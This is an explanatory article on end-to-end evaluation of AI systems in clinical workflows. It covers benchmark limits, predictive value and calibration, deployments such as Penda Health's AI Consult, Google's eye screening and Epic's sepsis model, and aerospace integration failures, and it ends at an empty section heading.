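# Evaluating AI models inside the workflows where they are used

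## Model, system and workflow: what is being evaluated

Researchers and companies usually evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Benchmarks work well for comparing models, but they do not show how a model will perform in real work, where it receives live data, runs inside other software and produces output that somebody has to act on. Each of these conditions can improve or worsen the result. End-to-end evaluation measures the result with all of them in place.

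### From the clinic note to the patient

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The clinician types the patient's complaint, the findings, the tests ordered, the diagnosis and the medicines into an electronic record. Each time the clinician leaves one of these fields, the record software sends everything entered so far to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends a prompt containing a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines, the task and examples of good responses. The model returns a color, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as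 a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician then decides whether to change the plan, and the patient goes home and may or may not recover.

The model in AI Consult is GPT-4o, a trained network that maps an input to an output. The prompt and the rule for when to call the model belong to the scaffold (also called a harness), the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. AI Consult's scaffold is simple. An agent, which is an AI that works through a task in many steps, needs a more complex scaffold that calls the model repeatedly, runs the searches or programs specified in the model's output and determines when the work stops.

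The system is the model together with its scaffold, data feeds and interface. One practical reason to distinguish the two is that Penda can replace GPT-4o with another model and keep the rest of AI Consult. Sun, Parker and colleagues found in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) that official definitions often blur the boundary. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface. The EU AI Act also treats a model as a component that needs additions, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. The European Commission says an AI agent usually counts as a system by that test. Liability can depend on where the boundary falls. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case over AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material. The court blamed the app's developers and not the underlying model, because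 it found that components of the system had elicited the behavior.

A workflow is the whole sequence of steps, by people and machines, in which the system's output is used. An operator is a person who supplies the system's input or acts on its output. At Penda the clinician does both. An end-to-end evaluation of AI Consult would therefore start with the note as the clinician typed it and finish with the patient's health. To approximate that endpoint, Korom and colleagues had physicians rate visit records for errors and used the clinics' routine follow-up calls, which recorded whether patients felt better. The physicians' ratings are a proxy outcome, a measure that stands in for the result people care about.

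Evaluators can also check parts of the chain. An integration test checks whether components work correctly when connected, for instance whether the record software sends the right fields to the model. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on live data but staff do not see its output. Penda ran AI Consult this way for the clinicians in its comparison group. Evaluators can measure reliance, which is how often operators follow the output, both when it is right and when it is wrong. They can also check for distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use, such as a change in the kinds of patients or in how staff write notes.

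### What a benchmark score measures

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark whose task closely resembles AI Consult's. A model has to judge whether a clinical text contains an error and, if so, find the sentence and correct it. The benchmark has 3,848 texts, each either correct or containing one planted error. For most of them, annotators took questions from medical board exams and wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient's story. The other 488 are real notes from three US hospital systems, and medical students inserted an error into half of them. Of the 925 texts in the test set, 475 contain an error.

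GPT-4o was right for 65.8% of the texts in the first of these tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, at 70.2%. Two doctors who worked on 569 of the texts scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

The 65.8% figure is how often one model, with one prompt, agreed with the answer key on one collection of texts. It is repeatable because the designers fixed conditions that vary in a clinic, such as whether the input is complete. In the hospital notes, every planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so the evidence needed to catch it was always there. A half-written clinic note may lack that evidence, for example when a prescription is wrong because of an allergy that nobody has typed in yet. The MEDEC prompt also specified that the text contained at most one error, which can't be guaranteed for a real visit.

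The score also comes from a single attempt at each text. AI Consult instead calls its model repeatedly as the note grows, so it has several chances to catch a mistake or raise a false alarm. The prompt makes some difference too, even when the task is fixed. When Ben Abacha and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 63.7%.

MEDEC scores the model's answer directly, with no operator in between, so a correct flag earns full credit even if a busy clinician would not have read it. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) want designers to declare such conditions on a standard form called a BenchmarkCard. The card covers, among other things, who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the information needed, whether the model gets one turn or several, and whether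 its output counts as the final decision. A hospital or company could then compare the card with its own setting, line by line. Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards change what anyone deploys.

Finally, the benchmark has an answer key, and answer keys are less reliable than they look. *MExAS* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses MEDEC, kept only the texts about a diagnosis, a cause or an organism, because questions of treatment and management are more open-ended. It also dropped 48 texts that referred to a missing figure. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, reports that its early grading marked correct answers wrong because of their format, and that some newer models could correct poor reference answers. A clinic has no answer key, so somebody has to judge afterwards whether a warning was right, and competent judges will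 sometimes disagree.

### Counting right and wrong warnings

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so it does not distinguish errors a tool misses from warnings it should not have given. The table below shows the two separately for a hypothetical tool that checks 1,000 notes, 40 of which contain an error.

| | Note contains an error | Note is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool warns | 32 | 192 | 224 |
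| Tool gives no warning | 8 | 768 | 776 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of erroneous notes that receive a warning, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of correct notes that receive no warning, here 768 of 960, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are right, here 32 of 224, or 14%.

Suppose the same tool now checks 1,000 notes of which half contain an error, which is close to the mix in MEDEC. It gives 400 right warnings and 100 wrong ones, and its positive predictive value is 80%. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are 80% in both cases. A clinician would find one of these tools useful and might soon stop reading the other's warnings, although nothing about the tool has changed. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general rule, in which prevalence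 is the share of cases that have the condition:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The rule treats sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, but Monaghan and colleagues note that in practice they can also differ between populations. Benchmark designers can at least vary the prevalence. The MExAS corpus, for example, contains 189 errors in 4,676 documents, or 4%, the same proportion as in the table.

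Many medical models return a probability instead of a yes or no, and their developers often report an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show the limits of the measure with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant and has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change the ranking of patients or the AUC, but doctors following the new probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC value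 makes a model useful. To judge usefulness, an evaluator has to weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm.

### The evaluation–deployment gap

Raman and colleagues define the evaluation–deployment gap as

R_D − R_B

where R_B is the model's performance on the benchmark and R_D its performance in use. A model that scores 90% on the benchmark and 75% in use has a gap of −15 points. One that goes from 70% to 80% has a gap of +10. The large negative gaps attract most of the attention, like the 61 points that Raman and colleagues take from an Oxford study of members of the public consulting chatbots.

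A positive gap can arise when operators discard bad warnings, when the scaffold supplies guidelines that the benchmark prompt lacked, or when live cases are easier than exam questions. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, report that some models with modest benchmark results have brought clinical benefits. AI Consult looks like an example. GPT-4o trailed both doctors on MEDEC, yet in the Kenyan study, which OpenAI funded, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors than clinicians without it.

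The gap can't be calculated from those two results, however, because R_D and R_B must be on the same scale. MEDEC counts texts classified correctly, while the Kenyan study counted clinicians' errors. The gap also differs from the benefit of using the tool. Suppose a model finds 90% of errors on a benchmark, and clinicians find 80% with its help and 70% without it. The gap is −10 points and the benefit is +10 points, so an evaluator who knows only the gap might reject a tool that helps.

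To find out where a gap comes from, Raman and colleagues split it into parts:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

Each Γ_a is the change in performance from dropping one of the benchmark's assumptions, for example by replacing expert-written notes with notes from real users. The equation is approximate, and the size of each Γ_a depends on the order in which the evaluator drops the assumptions. Raman and colleagues use it to roughly rank what to test first.

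### Two positions on benchmarks

In *Position*, Zhang and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are little evidence of whether a system is ready for use. They would use benchmarks to pick candidate models but never to justify deployment, for which they want prospective studies, which follow new cases as they arise. One version of their abstract says benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" readiness, while the version on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, says they "often tell us very little" about it. The weaker claim is empirical and could change as benchmarks improve, but the stronger one would hold regardless of any improvement.

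Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, extend the case beyond medicine with 28 disappointing deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law. They blame scores that measure a convenient substitute for the real goal, tests that measure performance at one moment when lasting skill matters, and averages that hide poor results for some groups. These cases show that benchmarks can mislead in many fields, but not how often, because they include no count of the deployments that went as the benchmark predicted.

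The US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepts in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose, but considers them particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. Warner and colleagues, for example, compared 61 models on medical tasks, and running a clinical trial of each model to draw up a shortlist would be impractical. The choice of benchmark still affects which models make the shortlist. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the study's tasks with checkable answers but eighth of twelve on its open-ended tasks.

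Supporters of this position also expect benchmarks to improve. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that researchers can test empirically whether a medical benchmark captures the real task it claims to represent. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, sorts benchmarks into levels, from isolated skills through tool use and dialogue to full clinical operation, and finds that new ones are appearing quickly at the upper levels. *MedErrBench* (2026) seeks to improve on MEDEC by adding languages, and criticizes research on medical errors for depending on a benchmark with one language and too few types of error.

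Both camps would use benchmarks to choose candidates, but they disagree about how much of the gap a better test could remove. Raman and colleagues take a middle position. In the Oxford case, they attribute about half of the gap to conditions that a benchmark could reproduce, such as real users' wording, and the rest to what people did with the answers, which has to be observed. They make an exception for coding, where they think an evaluation can represent deployment because the work fits in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Mondal and Bhardwaj disagree, citing research in which coding tools with high benchmark scores left security holes in nearly 40% of their solutions. But a benchmark can include a security check, so the example shows a problem with what those benchmarks scored more than with benchmarks in general.

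## Live inputs and how they differ from test data

Benchmark designers can drop unreadable images, complete the records and decide when each case begins. In use, a model's inputs come from whatever cameras, laboratories and record software a clinic has, and from staff who are busy with patients. Distribution shift can therefore start before the model produces any output. Two of the best-documented cases are an eye-screening system in Thailand and a sepsis model in US hospitals. Neither involved a language model, but poor images, late results and changed definitions can affect any model that depends on them.

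### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes during check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the country had 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients. Google had trained a model that detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

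In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how 11 Thai clinics used an AI system to screen for diabetic eye disease. Over eight months they observed screenings and interviewed nurses, while a separate study measured accuracy. A nurse photographed each eye, the clinic uploaded the image, and the system checked its quality before analyzing it for disease. Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With two images per patient, uploaded one at a time, a clinic could screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse described a morning when the clinic screened only 10 patients in two hours.

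The rejections were deliberate. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans, and a dark or blurred area can hide signs of disease, so giving no answer is safer than guessing. But an accuracy figure for usable images leaves out the patients whose images were rejected. If a system rejects 200 of 1,000 photographs and correctly reads 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for 720, or 72% of the total. When the study began, every patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eyes looked healthy. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes how the team changed this rule during the study by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' records to check whether a referral was necessary. This spared some patients the trip without changing the model.

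The model performed well in the field. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The model detected 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening disease, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images. Its specificity was 95.4%, against 95.5% for the specialists. Yet according to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*, between 8% and 39% of images in that study were rejected. The main weakness was getting usable images to the model, which a test on a finished image collection could not have revealed.

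Google has since expanded the program. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of patients screened at 45 Indian sites between 2019 and 2023. The photographs of 13% of these patients were ungradable. Among the rest, the system caught 97% of severe cases. In 2024 Google announced partnerships with three companies that aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the model had supported more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026.

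### Missing, late and differently coded fields

A model that uses health records depends on dozens of fields, which are filled in after different delays. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory posts the result at 9:30. If the finished record files the result under 8:00, a test built from that record gives the model the result 90 minutes before it would be available in use. In a live system, the field is still empty at 8:15, and the software has to substitute another value, perhaps yesterday's or a typical one.

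Most published evaluations would have trouble detecting differences between live inputs and test data, because they use records that were already complete. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that only 24% involved prospective deployment.

Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for hospitals, supplies a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the first hour, scores for patients without a complete blood count vary so much that Epic recommends ignoring those scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed that advice when they evaluated the model's second version in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). This excluded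 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The published performance results leave out those patients, but hospitals still have to recognize their sepsis by other means.

An empty field can also carry information. Doctors tend to order certain tests when they are worried, so a model may learn that the presence of a result signals danger. If the hospital starts ordering the test for everyone, having a result no longer signals danger, even though the laboratory's measurements are as accurate as before. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, cites such changes in test ordering and documentation as a reason a model can get worse while its patients stay much the same.

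Medical coding raises a similar problem, since two datasets can use the same word for different things. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes when it evaluated the first version of its model. Researchers at the University of Michigan used a clinical definition and got a much worse result. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Part of the difference between the two results therefore comes from the definition of sepsis and is not an evaluation–deployment gap.

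### Predictions that come too late

The Michigan study was an external validation, meaning a test on patients whose data wasn't used to build the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on past records of 27,697 Michigan Medicine patients, who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

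At the alert threshold studied, the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of about 33%). It still generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about one in eight of those hospitalizations involved sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

Timing explains part of the disagreement. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. If the score rises after the order and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis an hour later, this can count as a successful prediction in a test on past records, although the doctor learned nothing from the score. Wong, Otles and colleagues removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

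Kamran and colleagues examined the effect of timing more directly in 77,582 patients, in a study summarized by 2 Minute Medicine. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for predictions made before the first sign of treatment. The model's apparent skill had come largely from data that clinicians created when they acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

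Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters, using data collected after each site started using it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When they moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, which is good evidence that Epic fixed much of the timing problem.

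False alarms remain common, however. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. These figures count each patient once, even if they received several scores. Counting each score separately gives a worse result, but one closer to what staff would experience if every high score produced an alert. At Michigan there were 69 scores above the threshold for every one that preceded sepsis by four hours or less, and at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta there were 24.

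As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first.

### A different mix of patients

Even with perfect records, a model can perform differently because the patients are different. External validations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, although some of that spread reflects differences in method. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A likely reason is that very sick patients without sepsis can have the same abnormal pulse, temperature and blood results as patients who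 have it.

A different patient mix usually means a different prevalence too. The formula for positive predictive value given earlier has a shorter form that uses odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

Odds after an alert = odds before × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

For a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the factor in brackets is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. An alert always multiplies the odds by 8, but the starting odds depend on the clinic.

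| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before an alert | 1 to 4 | 1 to 49 |
| Odds after an alert | 8 to 4 | 8 to 49 |
| Right alerts per 1,000 patients | 160 | 16 |
| Wrong alerts per 1,000 patients | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 14% |

Moving the tool from a specialist ward to general screening could easily cause a change like this. Total alerts fall by about half, from 240 to 114, but correct alerts fall by nine-tenths. For 67% of alerts to be correct again at 2% prevalence, without losing sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

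In the Indian eye-screening data, for example, 3.7% of patients with gradable photographs had severe retinopathy. The system's sensitivity and specificity for it were above 96%, but its positive predictive value was 51%. For a broader category of sight-threatening disease, present in 10.1% of these patients, the positive predictive value was 68%, although sensitivity and specificity were both slightly lower.

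Differences in prevalence can give a model a lower positive predictive value at the hospital where its AUC is higher. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had its highest AUC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its positive predictive value was 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, where sepsis was more than three times as common, the AUC was 0.85 and the positive predictive value was 26%. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected.

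Most people in screening programs are healthy, so small differences in specificity have large effects on workload. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight commercial retinopathy systems on the same 201,438 English screening visits. All eight detected at least 95.8% of cases of the most advanced form of the disease, so they would look similar on that measure alone, but they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. Across the whole English program, the best system would remove 77% of visits from the human graders' queue and the worst would remove 26%.

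### Change over time

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. Kopanitsa measured it in four AI systems at one large healthcare organization over 18 to 24 months of routine use. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and its model, input definitions and alert thresholds stayed the same. Kopanitsa compared performance during validation before deployment, in the first six months of use, and in the months after that.

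The study used AUC and also calibration, which is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Statisticians summarize calibration by fitting a line:

Log-odds of the actual outcome = intercept + slope × log-odds of the prediction

Ideally, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high predicted risks too high and low ones too low. If the intercept is also negative, more of the predictions are too high.

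| System | AUC: validation | AUC: first 6 months | AUC: later | Slope: validation | Slope: first 6 months | Slope: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in specialty clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

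Between validation and the later period, AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.07 and the calibration slope fell by 0.14 to 0.30. System A's intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36. If its later slope and intercept describe a single fitted line, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%, and a predicted 5% to about 8%. Staff who escalated care above a fixed threshold would have been relying on inaccurate risk estimates, even though an AUC of 0.78 still looked acceptable.

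Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates earlier and more consistently than AUC. Systems A and B fit this pattern well. System D fits it less well because it had the largest fall in AUC and the smallest fall in calibration slope, so a hospital that monitored only calibration would have underestimated the system's decline.

Kopanitsa then looked for changes that accompanied the loss of calibration. Missing inputs had the most consistent association, with standardized coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42 in the four systems. Standardizing puts the indicators on a common scale, and a negative coefficient means that more missing data went with a lower slope. The coefficients for patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. In Systems A and B, the fields most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff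 notes.

These results are a good reason to suspect the data feeds first, but they do not show that the feeds caused the loss of calibration. Missing and late data tended to rise before or alongside that loss, and the pattern held when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, which supports a causal reading. However, the study had no comparison group, and another change, such as a new documentation policy or a busier hospital, could have affected both the data and the outcomes. Four systems measured monthly provide fewer than 100 data points, and quantities that all drift over two years will often correlate. The study also did not model how staff responded to the predictions, and a tool that helps prevent the outcomes it predicts will appear to overestimate risk.

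Selection may also explain a small initial drop, because systems are deployed when they do well in validation, and part of that result may be luck. Luck does not explain why all four systems continued to decline after the first six months. A hospital could test the data-feed explanation more directly by rescoring past cases with the late results filled in. If calibration recovered, the missing data would be the likely cause.

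The results don't show how large the declines would be at other hospitals. All four systems came from one organization, and Kopanitsa excluded systems that developers had retrained or adjusted during the study. The results therefore describe unmaintained models, which may decline more than maintained ones.

### Which checks catch which faults

Counting missing and late inputs is the easiest check, because a hospital can do it as each prediction runs, without waiting for outcomes, which took from one day to eight weeks in Kopanitsa's four systems. For photographs, the equivalent measure is the share that the system rejects. These counts can reveal poor capture, broken connections and slow laboratories if someone breaks them down by site and by field. An average rejection rate of 20% could hide one clinic at 8% and another at 39%.

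A field can be filled in and still be wrong, though. Counting missing entries will not detect a code whose meaning has changed, an old value that the software has carried forward, or a new mix of patients whose records are complete. In Kopanitsa's data, the measures of missing data, delays and other workflow changes added 21 to 28 percentage points to the share of variation in calibration that the statistical model could explain. That is several times what the population measures added, but these measures could still miss a lot of deterioration.

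Evaluators can detect some problems with live inputs by comparing the distribution of each input, and of the model's scores, with the validation data. A sudden jump in the average score may mean that an input was recoded or that many sicker patients have arrived. This check doesn't require outcome data, but it can miss changes in how inputs relate to outcomes when the inputs themselves look the same. For example, a better treatment may lower the risk for patients with identical test results.

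Calibration checks can catch that kind of change, along with a change in prevalence that the inputs do not reflect. They have to wait for outcomes, however, and they can be misleading when errors cancel out. If a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, and the actual risk is 15% on one ward and 5% on another of the same size, its overall calibration is perfect. The checks are also unreliable if the outcome is poorly defined. A sepsis model trained on billing codes can be well calibrated to those codes and still be poor at identifying which patients have sepsis.

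Checking performance by subgroup would separate the two wards. Subgroups can be defined by clinic, camera or time of day as well as by age, sex and race, and the first three are often more closely related to the faults described here. Subgroup analysis is limited by the number of cases. At MetroHealth, only seven encounters with sepsis involved patients in the race category "other", so one more miss would lower the measured sensitivity for that group by 14 percentage points. Reporting the number of cases beside each result at least helps readers judge which differences deserve attention.

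None of these checks reliably detects predictions that depend on information from the future. For example, a model that responds to antibiotic orders can have complete inputs, good calibration and similar results in every subgroup. To find this fault, an evaluator has to rebuild each record as it stood when the model ran, using the time each entry became available, and then score only the predictions made before clinicians acted. A silent trial makes the rebuilding unnecessary, since the system can only use what is in the record at that moment, but the evaluator still has to exclude predictions made after clinicians acted.

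## Integration testing: why working parts can make a failing system

Even when live inputs are good, they pass through several pieces of software before anyone sees a result. Each piece can pass its own tests while the whole system gives wrong answers. Aerospace engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, and their test methods and accident reports show where such faults arise. The methods only partly apply to AI, because nobody can write a complete specification for a trained model.

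### Testing from the parts to the whole

Engineers usually test a product at four levels. Unit tests check single parts, and integration tests come next. A system test covers the complete product, and an acceptance test shows whether the customer can use it for the intended job. The V-model pairs each level with a stage of design. The left arm of the V runs down from the users' needs to the design of single parts, and the right arm runs up from tests of those parts to a test of the whole. *Description of the Wedge Model* (2022), published by the systems engineering training company PPI, credits the V-model to Boehm in 1979. The table below applies the V-model to AI Consult, Penda Health's tool for checking clinicians' notes, using invented examples.

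| Design stage | Paired test | Example for AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Users' needs | Acceptance test | Clinicians in a working clinic make fewer errors with the tool |
| System requirements | System test | A complete visit record produces the right color within five seconds |
| Connections between parts | Integration test | The record software sends every field, and a red result opens a pop-up |
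| Design of single parts | Unit test | The code that builds the prompt includes the patient's allergies |

The textbook *Verification, Validation, and Testing of Engineered Systems* describes the same order of work, in which engineers check each element alone, then assess the system step by step as they join the elements. The *System Verification* entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, says that testing a joined group of elements means checking every interface and interaction between them. That work grows quickly, since five parts can have up to 10 pairwise connections and ten can have up to 45.

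Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as showing that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that it does its intended job in its intended environment, with typical users and under realistic conditions. Timing AI Consult's responses against a five-second limit would be verification, while finding out whether its warnings help clinicians would be validation. A benchmark is closer to verification, with the answer key in place of the requirements.

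NASA advises teams to find errors early and at the lowest possible level of integration, where changes disrupt the least. But a test derived from a requirement can't show that the requirement itself is wrong, so NASA also recommends validating throughout development, not only at delivery. PPI calls the basic V-model a valuable but very limited picture of how development really proceeds. A clinic that replaces its language model, for instance, has to repeat much of the integration and testing on the V's right arm, even if it changes nothing else.

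### Ariane 5: software outside its range

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused its software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. One routine aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this had let crews restart the countdown quickly after a late hold.

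The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. A backup unit with identical software had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

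Engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed that these three either could not physically grow too large or had a wide safety margin. This was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4.

Either of two tests could have exposed the fault. In the first, the supplier would have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight. Nobody ran this test, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The unit therefore passed verification against a specification that didn't cover the flight it would make. NASA's handbook also applies verification to reused products, but verification helps only if someone has updated the requirements for the new use.

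The second opportunity came in simulations of the complete flight. The team had planned to include the real inertial units but decided in 1992 to use software stand-ins, partly because the units had already been qualified on their own and partly because artificial test signals would make the simulation less precise. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments but thought the team should have sacrificed some precision to test the whole system. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. Developers of clinical software take a similar risk if they test it only with prewritten model responses. Such a test can show that a red warning opens a pop-up, but not what the model returns for a real note.

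### Mars Climate Orbiter: the right format and the wrong unit

Three years later, NASA lost a spacecraft because two programs used different units. The Mars Climate Orbiter fired small thrusters to remove momentum from its flywheels, and each firing slightly changed its path. Software on the ground wrote the size of each push to a file, which the navigators used to calculate the trajectory. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. A push of 10 pound-seconds, which is about 44.5 newton-seconds, therefore went into the file as 10, and the navigation software treated it as 10 newton-seconds.

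Each error was small, but the firings happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars at the closest point. Calculations after the loss gave an actual altitude of about 57 km, well below the 80 km minimum that the spacecraft could survive.

The same file also had formatting errors that kept the navigators from using it for the first four months of the flight. Engineers fixed them by April 1999. Within a week, the navigators saw signs that the data understated the effect of the firings, but they discussed the problem informally and never resolved it. Unlike a formatting error, which tends to stop a program so that somebody has to deal with it, a number in the wrong unit can pass through every program and still look plausible.

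An integration test would have caught this fault. Engineers could have run one firing of known size through the ground software and compared the number in the file with a hand calculation in newton-seconds. A longer test, from a simulated firing to the predicted trajectory, would also have caught it, but NASA's investigators found that the project had apparently not tested this software end to end. The spacecraft calculated the same quantities correctly in metric units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. In *Lost In Translation* (2009), NASA's case study of the loss, Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory blames "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end" rather than the original error.

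Careful verification would have caught the orbiter's error, because the software violated its specification. Ariane's inertial unit met its specification, and only a test under the new flight's conditions could have shown that the specification was wrong.

### Finding hazards when nothing is broken

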